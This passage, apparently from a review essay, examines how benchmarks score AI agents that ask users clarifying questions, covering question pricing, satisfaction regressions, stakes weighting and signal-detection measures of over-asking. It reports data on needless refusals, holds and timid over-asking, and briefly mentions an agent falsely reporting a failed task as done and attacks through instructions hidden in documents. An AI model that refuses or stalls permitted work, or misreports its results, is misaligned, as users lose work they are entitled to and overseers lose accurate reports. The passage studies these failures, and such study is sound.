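| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.0 | 0.17 | 5.9 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.0 | 0.07 | 6.5 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.0 | 0.16 | 4.8 | 0.24 |
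| Gemini 3 Flash | 21.0 | 0.15 | 4.2 | 0.10 |

Gain per question is most informative when two models gain the same amount. On tool use, GPT-5.2 and Sonnet both gained 32 points, but GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions, so a user should prefer Sonnet's way of asking.

Gain per question works worst as a measure on the office tasks. Gemini 3 Pro's 0.24 is the highest figure in the study, and it asked in only 18% of attempts. But the figures imply that it asked only about 20 questions in total, and its gain of 4.8 points is about four tasks out of 85. Opus asked perhaps 90 questions and solved about two more tasks than Gemini. Gemini's gain per question is three times as high, but someone who didn't mind answering questions would be better off with Opus.

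With so few tasks, chance also has a large effect on the results. Gemini 3 Flash never asked a question on the coding tasks, yet its average progress was 7.0 points higher when it had the tool for asking them. Sonnet solved 79% of the same tasks without help, more than any other model, and gained nothing from the few questions it asked. Its gain per question is therefore zero, as it would be for a model that asked only pointless questions.

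The average gain per question can stay the same even when extra questions add progress. When Pu and colleagues told Sonnet that the user was a busy executive, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points of progress on the tool-use tasks. With the ordinary instructions, it asked 186 and gained 23.3. Both come to 0.13 points per question, although the extra 62 questions brought another 6.6 points. Whether that gain justified the extra questions depends on how much a question burdens the user, which Pu and colleagues leave to future work.

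### Where a price can come from

Most evaluators assume a price. Dong and colleagues assumed several and reported results for each. This is the honest way to use an assumed price, because readers can see whether the ranking changes and use the results for the price that best fits their own circumstances. They can't do this with a single assumed price, such as RegretBench's λ.

Alternatively, the evaluator can start from the user's time. If the traveller earns $60 an hour, a question that takes her half a minute to answer and another minute to recover from costs $1.50. To convert this to a success score between 0 and 1, the evaluator divides it by what a correct booking is worth to her. If a correct booking is worth $30, the evaluator subtracts 0.05 for the question. Wages are easy to look up, but they don't account for stress and annoyance. Horvitz and Apacible's method of asking people what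 they would pay to avoid an interruption could include both, if people can judge such amounts.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* shows how to break a time-based price into parts. For several agents that share one person, the total cost is

Σᵢ (wᵢ × periods until task i is done + cᵢ × searches + κᵢ × questions sent) + η × questions answered.

Here κᵢ is the cost of notifying the person, η is the cost of her time to answer, wᵢ is the cost of each period of delay, and cᵢ is the cost of each attempt by the agent to find the answer itself. If the agent withdraws a question before she answers, the question costs only κᵢ.

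Suppose notifying the traveller costs 0.2, answering costs her 0.5, and each period of delay costs 0.1. If the agent is idle for four periods before she replies, the question costs 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.1. If it has four periods of other work to do on the same booking, the wait delays nothing and the question costs 0.7. The cost of the same question therefore depends on when the agent asks it. It also depends on what the other agents need, and the study proves that no rule based on each task separately can always be optimal. An evaluator would still have to estimate κ and η, but an experiment could at least measure them.

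### Fitting prices to user satisfaction

A third approach infers the price of a question from how satisfied users are. *PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) proposed this for telephone systems that people talked to. It compares two example train timetable services. System A checks everything ("Do you want to go from Trento to Milano? Yes or no?"), while system B goes straight to the next question and lets the caller correct any mistakes. A gets more details right, but its conversations are about twice as long. Which is better depends on how much length matters compared with accuracy.

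PARADISE leaves that to the callers. Each completes a task and fills in a satisfaction survey, and a linear regression then finds the weights that best predict the survey results. The formula is

Performance = α × N(κ) − Σᵢ wᵢ × N(cᵢ).

In this formula, κ is task success, cᵢ are costs such as the number of utterances or the response time, and α and wᵢ are the fitted weights. Task success is the share of details that the system and caller got right, corrected for lucky guesses: κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)), where P(A) is the actual share and P(E) is the share expected by chance. The function N(x) = (x − mean) / standard deviation puts κ and the costs on a common scale, so seconds and utterances can be compared.

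Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with invented data for 16 callers. The regression gave task success a weight of 0.40 and repair utterances, which correct misunderstandings, a weight of 0.78. System B scored 0.44 and System A scored −0.44, even though B got fewer details right. The total number of utterances had no significant effect once the model included repairs, because the two were closely related.

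These weights are not yet a price per utterance, because they apply to standard deviations. Dividing each weight by the standard deviation of its measure gives a price in units of task success:

price = (w / σ_c) / (α / σ_κ).

For the invented data, this is (0.78 / 11.9) / (0.40 / 0.337), or about 0.055 for each repair utterance. An evaluator with real survey data could calculate a price per question the same way.

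This method is attractive because users, not the evaluator, determine how much questions count against the agent. *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), a review, describes PARADISE as still a widely used baseline. But the weights don't transfer well, and Walker and colleagues themselves warned against applying a formula from one system or task to another. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports that PARADISE's predictions were much better for one telephone system, TOOT, than for another, ANNIE, and that it could not tell different groups of users apart.

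Hajdinjak and Mihelič (2006), in *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework*, found that the weights can change completely even within one project. They tested a spoken weather service in two experiments, with 76 and 68 users. In both, a hidden person did the speech recognition so that recognition errors wouldn't dominate the results. That person also decided what the service should say in the first experiment, while a program did so in the second.

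In the first experiment, the best predictor of dissatisfaction was how often the service had no data to offer (a weight of −0.69). In the second, it was the share of the service's turns spent checking something already said (−0.30), followed by the time taken (−0.23). The two formulas had no predictors in common. An evaluator would therefore have given checking questions no penalty based on the first experiment, but the largest penalty based on the second.

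After Hajdinjak and Mihelič removed outliers, the formulas explained 58% of the variation in satisfaction in the first experiment and 26% in the second, up from 44% and 18%. The researchers also relay a criticism of the survey, which adds up answers about things as different as the clarity of the voice, the pace of the conversation and whether the caller would use the service again. The sum is meaningful only if all the answers measure the same underlying attitude.

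Satisfaction has further problems as a basis for pricing questions. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) notes that a rating of a whole conversation can't show which turn caused the dissatisfaction. Agents also tend to ask more on hard tasks, which people find less satisfying, so a regression could attribute the effect of difficulty to the questions and set their price too high. The price can also come out too low. People in Zheng and colleagues' experiment were less alert to mistakes but more satisfied after answering questions, which would push the fitted price below zero. In *PersonaCUABench*, failed tasks could look finished to simulated users because the agent had misreported the result, and misreporting was associated with higher satisfaction. A price fitted to such ratings would favour an agent that skips a necessary question and then wrongly announces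 that the booking is done.

An evaluator could remove some of this bias by randomly varying how many questions an agent asks on the same task and telling users the true result before they rate it. The resulting price would apply only to the kind of task and user in the trial.

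## Whether one price per question can fit tasks of different stakes

Most evaluations that charge for questions charge the same price for each one, with good reason. Anyone can work out the score by counting the questions in a log. Two teams that test different agents a year apart can compare their results if both use the same price. An evaluator who publishes the price before testing can't adjust it afterwards to favor a particular agent.

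That last advantage is easy to lose. Zhang and colleagues fixed the weights in their measure of user effort before they collected any human judgments, but they chose the price of a unit of effort, 0.03, after the evaluation. They disclose this, and their break-even prices don't depend on the choice. But every cap they tested on customer-service tasks beats unlimited asking on average at a price of 0.03, and none does at 0.01.

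A theoretical argument also supports a single price. In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) consider a language model that can answer or refuse a query. They assume that each needless refusal sends the user elsewhere for help and so takes one unit from a shared budget. Using linear programming duality, they prove that the best policy under such a budget is also the best when every needless refusal has the same penalty, equal to the budget's shadow price. The penalty doesn't vary with the stakes because each needless refusal takes one unit of help whatever the query is about, so the stakes matter only through the loss from a wrong answer.

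The same reasoning supports a single price for questions only if three assumptions hold. The most important is that the score measures outcomes in units that reflect the stakes. The other two are that every question is equally burdensome, whether it is the first or the tenth, and that all users value their attention equally.

### When every success counts the same

Suppose an agent has 100 tasks. A mistake loses 1 on 80 of them and 50 on the other 20. If it doesn't ask, the agent gets 10% of each kind wrong. A question always prevents the mistake and costs the user 0.5. (The numbers in this example and its variations are the author's own and come from no study.)

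A question is well worth asking on a high-stakes task, where it prevents an expected loss of 0.1 × 50 = 5, but not on a low-stakes task, where it prevents an expected loss of only 0.1. The table compares four agents. The score on the right is 1 for a success or 0 for a failure, minus a price k for each question.

| The agent asks about | Loss from mistakes | Cost of questions | True total loss | Score |
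|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 high-stakes tasks | 8 | 10 | 18 | 92 − 20k |
| Every task | 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 − 100k |
| No task | 108 | 0 | 108 | 90 |
| 20 of the low-stakes tasks | 106 | 10 | 116 | 92 − 20k |

The best agent and the worst get the same score at every price. The agent that always asks scores highest when the price k is below 0.1, the agent that never asks scores highest when k is above 0.1, and all four tie at exactly 0.1, so the calibrated agent is never alone in first place.

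No choice of k can fix this. A question benefits the user when e × L > c, where e is the chance of a mistake, L the loss from it and c the cost of asking. A question raises the expected score when e > k. This second condition doesn't include L, so the scoring is the same for all 100 tasks. Adding more high-stakes tasks to the benchmark wouldn't help, because a question would still add 0.1 to the expected score on each of them.

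The same score works much better when tasks differ in uncertainty than when they differ in stakes. Suppose every mistake is equally bad, but the agent has a 2% chance of error on 80 tasks and a 50% chance on the other 20. If each question has a price of k, asking only about the uncertain 20 scores 98.4 − 20k, always asking scores 100 − 100k, and never asking scores 88.4. Asking only about the uncertain tasks scores highest at any price between 0.02 and 0.5. A fixed price can therefore reward an agent for responding to uncertainty while giving it no credit for responding to stakes.

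If the high-stakes tasks are also the clearer ones, the score can reverse the true order of the policies. This pattern may be common, since people probably specify a large bank transfer more carefully than a lunch order. Suppose the losses are the original 1 and 50, but the agent's chance of error is 20% on the low-stakes tasks and 5% on the high-stakes ones. Of the natural policies, asking about only the 20 high-stakes tasks then has the lowest true loss, 26. Always asking loses 50, never asking loses 66, and asking about only the 80 low-stakes tasks loses 90. At every price between 0.05 and 0.2, the score ranks the worst of these policies first and the best one last.

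### Weighting outcomes by their stakes

In the first example, the evaluator can get the true losses of 18, 50, 108 and 116 with a single price per question by subtracting 1 for each low-stakes mistake, 50 for each high-stakes mistake and 0.5 for each question. Dong and colleagues scored their mixed-stakes experiment this way, whereas Ta and colleagues count every correctly identified intention as 1.

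If outcomes are weighted by their stakes, the price of a question doesn't have to be accurate. The calibrated agent comes first at any price between 0.1, the expected loss that a question prevents on a low-stakes task, and 5, the expected loss it prevents on a high-stakes task. If every success counts as 1, a question prevents an expected loss of 0.1 on both tasks, so the calibrated agent doesn't come first at any price.

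The weights can be rough too. At a price of 0.5 and an error rate of 10%, a question is worth asking if a mistake would lose more than 5. An evaluator who guessed that high-stakes mistakes lose 10, when they actually lose 50, would still correctly pick the calibrated agent. But if she guessed 4, the agent that never asks would appear to lose 16 and the calibrated agent 18, so she would wrongly pick the one that never asks.

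### Unequal questions and unequal users

Some questions burden the user more than others, and Zhang and colleagues' annotators found some conversations more tiring than others with the same number of questions. A defender of the flat price can reply that these differences may largely average out when agents are compared over many tasks.

Zhang and colleagues' data partly support this reply. They rescored the same conversations under several definitions of cost. A cap of one question saved 70% of messages, 68% of individual questions (after splitting messages that asked several things) and 73% of the full cost, including surcharges. Counting messages put pairs of models in the same order as the full cost in 237 of 252 comparisons. The average can still mislead in particular cases. When Grok-4.6 reviewed its own questions on telecom tasks with a cap of one, it saved 17% of messages but only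 8% of the full cost.

Differences in burden may also matter less than differences in stakes. On Zhang and colleagues' scale, the price of the most burdensome question is at most three times that of the least burdensome one. In the example, a high-stakes question would still be worth asking at a price of 2 instead of 0.5, because it prevents an expected loss of 5.

The tenth question may burden the user more or less than the first, depending on when the agent asks it. A second question in the same message may add less burden than the first, since the user has already stopped what she was doing. Over a long day, each question may burden her more than the last, and her answers may become less reliable as she gets used to being asked. Dong and colleagues defend a constant price, arguing that modeling mental load is an unsolved research problem and that a speculative model would make the results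 harder to interpret.

A flat price per question is reasonable for comparing agents that ask two or three questions, but less reasonable when one agent asks five times as many as another. Suppose that in the first example the nth question costs the user 0.05 × n, so that the first costs 0.05 and the hundredth costs 5. The calibrated agent's 20 questions then cost 10.5, about the same as at a flat 0.5. But 100 questions cost 252.5 instead of 50, and the agent that always asks goes from second-best to worst. A flat price estimated from agents that ask rarely would not reflect this rising cost.

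A rising price would correct the mistake but make scores less comparable, because an agent's score on one task would depend on how much it had asked on earlier tasks. An evaluator can instead keep the flat price and report how many questions the agent would ask in a normal day's work.

Users also differ in how much they value their attention, but the same agent can be the best choice for users with different prices per question. When outcomes are weighted by stakes, every user whose price is between 0.1 and 5 should choose the calibrated agent in the example. When success is scored as 0 or 1, the agent that always asks would rank first for a user whose price is 0.09, but the agent that never asks would rank first for a user whose price is 0.11.

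Lei and colleagues found similar stability in the ranking of 20 real models. They varied the penalty for a needless refusal from 0 to 64, keeping the loss from a typical wrong answer at 2. The ranking changed little between 0.5 and 4, more noticeably at 8, and substantially from 16 upwards. As the penalty rose, the advantage shifted from cautious models to those that answered more. An evaluator who is unsure of the price can publish rankings for a range of prices instead of a single ranking.

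### How benchmarks weight mistakes

UtilityBench, the benchmark that Lei and colleagues built, has 15,000 queries from existing tests. Half of them have an answer. On the other half, the model should refuse, ask for clarification or correct a false premise, and the benchmark counts all of these as refusals. A correct answer or a justified refusal earns 1, a needless refusal loses 2, and a wrong answer loses an amount L that is specific to the query. If the model knows that a query is answerable, it should answer when its chance p of being right satisfies

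p ≥ (L − C) / (1 + L),

where C is the penalty for a needless refusal. With C at 2, the model should always answer if a mistake would lose 2 or less. If a mistake would lose 100, it should answer only when it is at least 97% sure.

To estimate L, Lei and colleagues showed language models four queries at a time. The models picked the one where a wrong answer would do the most harm to an ordinary adult who relied on it, and the one where it would do the least. A Bradley–Terry statistical model then converted these choices into losses from 0.07 to 105, with an average of 5.1. Twenty-five graduate students made the same kind of choices for 1,500 of the queries, and their ranking correlated at 0.71 with the language models' ranking.

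The ranking is more trustworthy than the ratios between the losses. In a Bradley–Terry model, a ratio of 50 means that judges would pick one query as the more harmful 50 times as often as the other, not that its harm is 50 times as great. Nearly everyone would agree that losing $200 is worse than losing $100, so that pair could get a very high ratio. Lei and colleagues also chose the overall scale, setting the median loss at 2 because people often give losses about twice the weight of equal gains.

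The benchmark's overall score runs from 0 to 1. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable queries correctly, the highest share of any model, but its overall score was only 0.73. Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 62% correctly and had the best overall score, 0.82. Gemini avoided more of the serious mistakes, but it also refused 92% of the queries it should have refused, compared with 62% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it is unclear how much of its lead comes from the severity weights.

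*SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) tests whether a model lets an agent take a proposed step, such as wiring a payment, or holds it for review. The main ranking is unweighted, but a secondary score weights each error 1, 2 or 4, depending on how hard the step is to reverse. The weights apply to needless holds as well as to unsafe steps, which defeats much of their purpose. If a step has weight w and a chance q of being unsafe, taking it has an expected penalty of q × w, and holding it has an expected penalty of (1 − q) × w. The weight cancels out, so the model should hold the step whenever q is above 50%, whether the step is saving a draft or deleting a production database.

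The choice of weights also affects the conclusions about current models. Across 30 model set-ups, Serdar and Mertayak counted 471 needless holds and 15 unsafe steps that a model let through, with nearly equal opportunities for both. Even if every unsafe step had a weight of 4 and every needless hold a weight of 1, the unsafe steps would total only 60, against 471 for the needless holds. The unsafe steps would outweigh the needless holds if they were on average more than 31 times as bad, as deleting a production database surely would be.

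Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use an equally narrow scale. When an agent breaks a rule, such as one against exposing personal data, a language model judges the severity as low, medium or high, which counts as 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The safety score is

1 − (chance of a violation) × (average severity of a violation).

An agent that commits a high-severity violation on 1% of its tasks gets the same score, 0.99, as one that commits a low-severity violation on 4%. Few users would consider the two agents equally good if the high-severity violation meant losing their data.

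Rabanser and colleagues leave this score out of their overall average for reliability because averaging could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. They treat safety as a hard constraint instead. The same concern applies to stakes-weighted scores, even those with a wider scale. In an average, a 1% chance of losing 5,000 counts the same as a certain loss of 50, although a user might be able to absorb only the second. Evaluators who use weighted averages should also report the worst losses.

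Other benchmarks grade severity but then discard most of that information by applying a cut-off. *Inquesto Score* (2026), a protocol for testing voice agents, rates each type of failure from 1 to 5 for severity and fails any call with a failure rated 3 or higher. A reply that comes more than three seconds late therefore fails the call, just as a critical failure does. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), language models score each run from 0 to 5, but the main result is the share of runs that score 3 or higher. This brings back the problem in the worked example, because every failure at or above the cut-off counts the same.

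Ignoring differences in severity can change an evaluation's conclusion. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) examines agents that encounter malicious instructions hidden in documents. In one case, a defense reduced the share of attacks that succeeded but made the worst outcomes more severe, so it would have looked like an improvement if only successful attacks were counted.

The rubric in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) grades agents from 0 to 3, with lower grades for risky steps taken without the user's permission. A step that would probably cause mild harm gets a 1, as does a step that might cause severe harm. The grade therefore reflects both likelihood and severity, as an expected loss does. But an agent could avoid every low grade by asking permission before each step, because the rubric doesn't penalize needless questions.

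### Lower prices and exemptions

An evaluator who wants to keep scoring success as 0 or 1 can lower the price of questions on high-stakes tasks instead. The right price for a task is the burden of the question divided by the loss from a mistake. In the first example, that is 0.5/50 = 0.01 on the high-stakes tasks and 0.5/1 = 0.5 on the others. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) uses the same ratio for models that can decline to answer. The target error rate is the loss from declining divided by the loss from an error, so it falls as the stakes rise.

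| The agent asks about | True total loss (rank) | Score with tiered prices (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 high-stakes tasks | 18 (1) | 91.8 (1) |
| Every task | 50 (2) | 59.8 (4) |
| No task | 108 (3) | 90.0 (2) |
| 20 of the low-stakes tasks | 116 (4) | 82.0 (3) |

Tiered prices rank the calibrated agent first, but they rank the agent that always asks for help last when it should be second. Each price gives the agent the right incentive on the task it applies to, but the total score is wrong because a success on a high-stakes task adds only one point. Tiered prices may be good enough for finding the best policy, but a leaderboard that ranks imperfect agents should weight outcomes by their stakes.

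Exempting required confirmations is simpler. Suppose the rules require confirmation on each of the 20 high-stakes tasks and the evaluation doesn't charge for those questions. An agent that asks only the required questions scores 92, and one that also asks about the other 80 tasks scores 100 − 80k. Any price k above 0.1 now favors the first agent, as it should. But the people who wrote the rules have already identified the high-stakes tasks, so the evaluation doesn't show whether the agent could identify them itself. An agent that ignores the rules and never asks scores 90, only 2 points less than the first agent, unless the evaluation also fails it for skipping a required confirmation.

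Exempting required requests also leaves a large part of the conversation without a price. With no cap on questions, agents in Zhang and colleagues' customer-service tests sent an average of 3.44 required requests and 2.84 discretionary ones per task. The language model that sorted the requests agreed with human labels 91% of the time, and each disagreement affected whether a request was priced.

The accounting also gives agents no reason to add an optional question to a required confirmation. The agent is charged for one question either way, even though sending the two separately interrupts the user twice.

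A price or cap that covers only discretionary questions may also discourage confirmations that no rule requires. Without a cap, 76% of the discretionary requests in the same study were clarifications, 5% were confirmations and 19% were suggestions for the user to consider. With a cap of one, 94% were clarifications. Clarification may be the best use of a single question on most tasks, but an agent should often ask for confirmation before a high-stakes step that no rule covers. A score that counts every failure equally gives the agent little reason to save its question for such a step.

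### Who decides the stakes

Weighting outcomes offers less protection than a fixed price, since an evaluator could adjust hundreds of weights, rather than one price, after seeing the results. She can guard against this by fixing the weights before testing. *Inquesto Score* ties severity to the type of failure in advance, and Lei and colleagues use one fixed set of losses for every model.

An evaluator can also derive the weights from the agent's tools. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* uses a program to compute the severity of an agent's actions from a description of what each tool does. For example, giving an outsider standing access to a sensitive document is more severe than taking an action with no effect outside the system. Ratings from a panel of language models largely matched the program's, but the panel tended to miss harm that built up over a chain of steps. A program like this leaves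 less to the evaluator's discretion, although someone still has to describe the tools and decide how much worse one effect is than another.

But a tool's description can't show what a mistake would mean for a particular user. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), which grades factual errors from 0 to 4, gives a wrong middle name as an example of a minor error, grade 1. The same error on the traveller's airline ticket might keep her off the plane. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) accounts for such differences by rating how likely a piece of advice is to harm a specific user. Advice to take on a large debt gets the highest rating if the user has no income.

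With simulated users, the designer can include the stakes in each user's private instructions. One traveller might have a refundable ticket and a free weekend, while another has a non-refundable ticket to her sister's wedding. The designer doesn't need an exact loss for either traveller. In the first example, the designer only has to judge whether a mistake would lose more or less than 5, ten times the price of the question.

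The agent also needs a way to learn the stakes, or the score will partly measure luck. It could look up the fare conditions, or the evaluator could state the penalty for a mistake. Research on models that may decline to answer suggests that stating the penalty isn't enough. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) found that leading models at the time were "effectively penalty-blind" when the prompt stated the penalty for errors. Training with a fixed penalty changed how cautious models were, but separate models trained for each penalty outperformed one model that had to adapt to all of them.

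*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews other studies of this kind, whose results are mixed. In one study, leading models refused more often as the penalty grew, but not in the way that would have maximized their score. In another, an instruction to abstain had more effect than the size of the penalty.

The range of penalties in such tests is also often narrow. Some evaluations tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, which is equivalent to awarding 1 point for a right answer and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) gives 0.75 and 0.9 as thresholds in use, which correspond to penalties of only 3 and 9.

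Lei and colleagues tried a different prompt, which told four models to consider the possible harm before answering but didn't state a penalty. It raised every model's overall score, but simply reminding the models that they could refuse worked better for three of the four. Qwen3.7 Plus, for example, scored 0.663 with no extra instruction, 0.666 when told to consider the harm and 0.768 with the reminder. The models apparently had trouble judging the stakes from the query alone.

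These results measure when models decline to answer. Agents may respond to stakes better when they can instead ask a user, who can supply the missing fact. An evaluator could test this by giving the same agent the same tasks with different penalties, as *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) does for models that can abstain.

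## Telling calibrated deference from timid over-asking

Even after weighting mistakes by their stakes and setting a price for questions, an evaluator may not know why an agent scores badly. The agent may be able to tell which tasks need a question but ask about many others out of caution, or it may be unable to tell them apart. Different instructions might reduce excess caution, but they won't help an agent that can't tell which tasks need a question.

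### Threshold and discrimination

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates an agent's threshold for asking from its discrimination. Suppose the agent has some degree of doubt about each task and asks when that doubt reaches the threshold. Its discrimination is how much more doubt it has about tasks that need a question than about tasks that don't.

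Let H be the share of tasks needing a question on which the agent asks, and F the share of the other tasks on which it asks anyway. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is 1.28. Discrimination is d′, which is zero for an agent that asks at random. The threshold is c, which is positive for an agent reluctant to ask and negative for one that asks readily.

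The table gives an invented example with 50 tasks of each kind.

| Agent | Asks when needed | Asks when not needed | Discrimination (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 2.56 | 0.00 |
| B | 48 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 0.91 | −1.30 |
| B, told to ask sparingly | 15 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 0.88 | +0.96 |

The new instruction cuts B's questions from 88 to 19 but doesn't make B better at telling which tasks need one. B's precision, the share of its questions that were needed, rises from 55% to 79%. That isn't evidence of better judgment, because any agent that can partly tell these tasks apart will show such a rise if it asks only when it is most in doubt. To ask on 45 of the tasks that need a question, as A does, B would also have to ask on about 32 of the tasks that don't.

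The average number of questions is also a poor guide to whether an agent's deference is calibrated. A asks 50 questions in 100 tasks, but an agent that tossed a coin to decide whether to ask one in each task would ask as many on average.

With only 50 tasks of each kind, each d′ is uncertain by about ±0.7. That is precise enough to distinguish A from B, but not to show that the instruction left B's discrimination unchanged.

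Calibrated deference takes both good discrimination and a threshold for asking that depends on the stakes. More discrimination is always better, but the right threshold falls as the stakes rise, because a smaller chance of error is then enough to justify a question.

### Whether the distinction holds for language models

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, applied this theory to the decision whether to act at all. (They are a different team from the one that tested the value-of-information rule.) Two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had almost the same accuracy (0.65 and 0.64) on an existing test of when to call a tool. One rarely called the tool even when it should have, and the other called it on most examples. An evaluator who saw only the accuracy would not know that the two need opposite corrections.

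The threshold was also fairly easy to move separately from discrimination. Dong and colleagues shifted the internal activations of five models in a direction associated with acting. Mistral-Small-24B then called the tool on 55% of examples instead of 37%, and its accuracy fell by about three points. They also trained four models to imitate shifted copies of themselves. All four became more likely to act, with no significant change in discrimination. Training on correct answers did improve discrimination, but only on the kind of question used in training, which suggests that improving discrimination is much harder than moving the threshold.

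*Represented but misread* (2026) found a similar pattern when models judged whether an AI had written a text. Raising the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% moved the threshold in 48 of 72 comparisons and left discrimination roughly unchanged. In the other 24, the models gave nearly every text the same answer at either share. The threshold therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, and an evaluation that uses one prompt measures only one of the model's possible thresholds.

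Agents show the same split. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. The agent should carry out one task in each pair and refuse or ask for clarification on the other. It gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so always acting and always refusing both score zero, and choosing between them at random can't score above 25%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 59.5% and 59.4%. But Gemini handled 90.5% of the should-act tasks correctly and 65.4% of the others, while Opus handled 76.5% and 79.0%.

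A new version of a model can also differ from the old one mainly in its threshold for acting. DeepSeek V4 Pro did better than V3.2 on tasks it should carry out (87.0% against 82.4%) and worse on tasks where it should hold back (42.8% against 52.1%). These rates give a d′ of 0.94 for V4 Pro and 0.98 for V3.2, so there is no sign that the new model was better at telling the two kinds of task apart. The d′ values are rough, because an agent can fail a task it should carry out without having held back.

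### Changing the instructions

*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) ran almost the same experiment as the one with agent B. It tested agents that build predictive models from data, using complete tasks and incomplete copies of them. In 51 pairs, the copy hid which column the agent should predict. For example, a task about bicycle rentals originally asked the agent to predict the column "count". The copy renamed that column "val_1", placed it next to a decoy called "val_2" with the same distribution of values, and asked only for the "value". In another 61 pairs, the copy left out how the submission would be scored, so the agent couldn't tell whether to submit probabilities or yes/no labels.

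Before building anything, the agent could look at the data and then write either one question of under 50 words or NONE. A language model answered any question. The open wording offered the agent the chance to ask, without conditions. The strict wording instructed it to ask only if it couldn't solve the task from the request and the data, and warned of a penalty for unnecessary questions.

The table shows how often each model asked. The last column is calculated from the published rates, assuming each rate covers all 51 or 61 tasks.

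| Model | Open: incomplete (%) | Open: complete (%) | Strict: incomplete (%) | Strict: complete (%) | d′: open → strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Column to predict hidden* | | | | | |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98 | 88 | 96 | 2 | 0.7 → 3.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 | 51 | 94 | 0 | 1.9 → 3.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 2 | – → 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 100 | 98 | 51 | 8 | 0.4 → 1.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94 | 65 | 33 | 4 | 1.1 → 1.2 |
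| *Scoring rule hidden* | | | | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 33 | 70 | 0 | 2.8 → 2.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95 | 95 | 16 | 5 | 0.0 → 0.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 5 | 5 | – → 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 79 | 87 | 0 | 5 | −0.3 → −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 87 | 0 | 0 | 1.3 → – |

The strict wording reduced or left unchanged every rate in the table, on both incomplete and complete tasks. GPT-5.4 resembles agent B when the column is hidden. It stopped asking most of its useful questions along with the useless ones, and its discrimination hardly changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro's threshold also moved when the scoring rule was hidden, but its discrimination was high under both wordings.

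Gemini 3 Flash doesn't fit this pattern. When the column was hidden, the strict wording removed nearly all of its needless questions and almost none of its useful ones. It could evidently tell the tasks apart, but the open wording gave it no reason to ask selectively. Asking carried no penalty, so an agent that always accepts the offer isn't necessarily timid. Consistent with this, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked about matters of style in 88% of its runs on complete tasks of this kind.

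When the scoring rule was hidden, four of the five models almost stopped asking. They may have taken the strict wording literally, because an agent can always submit something without knowing how it will be scored. They may also not have noticed that the rule was missing. In separate runs where the agents could not ask, Stoisser and colleagues checked whether the agents' reasoning or code acknowledged the missing information. Each model failed to acknowledge the missing scoring rule in at least 91% of its runs. When the column was hidden, Gemini 3 Flash explicitly noted the problem in 64% of runs, but in those runs its final answer never invited the user to correct its choice. An agent can therefore recognize an ambiguity and still not tell the user, in which case the problem is its threshold for speaking up rather than its ability to detect the ambiguity.

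Values of d′ deserve caution when the rates behind them are near 0% or 100%. The formula gives infinity for a rate of exactly 0% or 100%, so the calculation here adds half a case to each count and one to each total. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses the same correction to measure how well people recognize AI teammates. The correction keeps d′ finite, but an agent that asks on every task could still have any level of discrimination. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), hit rates sat at the ceiling, so d′ and c both depended only on false alarms. An evaluator needs at least one wording or price at which the agent asks on some tasks and not on others.

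### Telling the agent the price

"Ask sparingly" leaves the agent to guess how sparingly. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, instead gave the assistant a number. Its prompt states a price α for each clarifying question and a price β for each word of the final answer. The assistant can guess what an ambiguous question means, answer several interpretations at once, or ask. Its reward is

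R = accuracy − α × (clarifying questions) − β × (words in the final answer),

with accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. If a question would raise the expected accuracy from 50 to 65 without changing the length of the answer, the assistant should ask at a price of 2 but not at a price of 20. The price per word discourages the long answers that let a model avoid asking without deciding anything.

Berant and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma 2 9B, on conversations with a copy of itself that played the user. For each possible meaning of a question, they generated 192 conversations with prices drawn at random from three values of α (0, 2 and 20) and three of β (0.1, 0.7 and 5). For each pair of prices, they found the course of action with the highest average reward across all the meanings, then trained the model on the best conversations that followed it. Averaging matters because a lucky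 guess earns a high reward, so a model trained on individual successes would learn to guess. They repeated the procedure three times.

The evaluation used two sets of questions. AmbigQA has factual questions, such as how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, which could mean the men's team or the women's. PACIFIC has questions about financial tables that only the assistant can see. The results table shows how often models asked the user a question at each price.

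| Model | Questions | Asks at α = 0 (%) | At α = 2 (%) | At α = 20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
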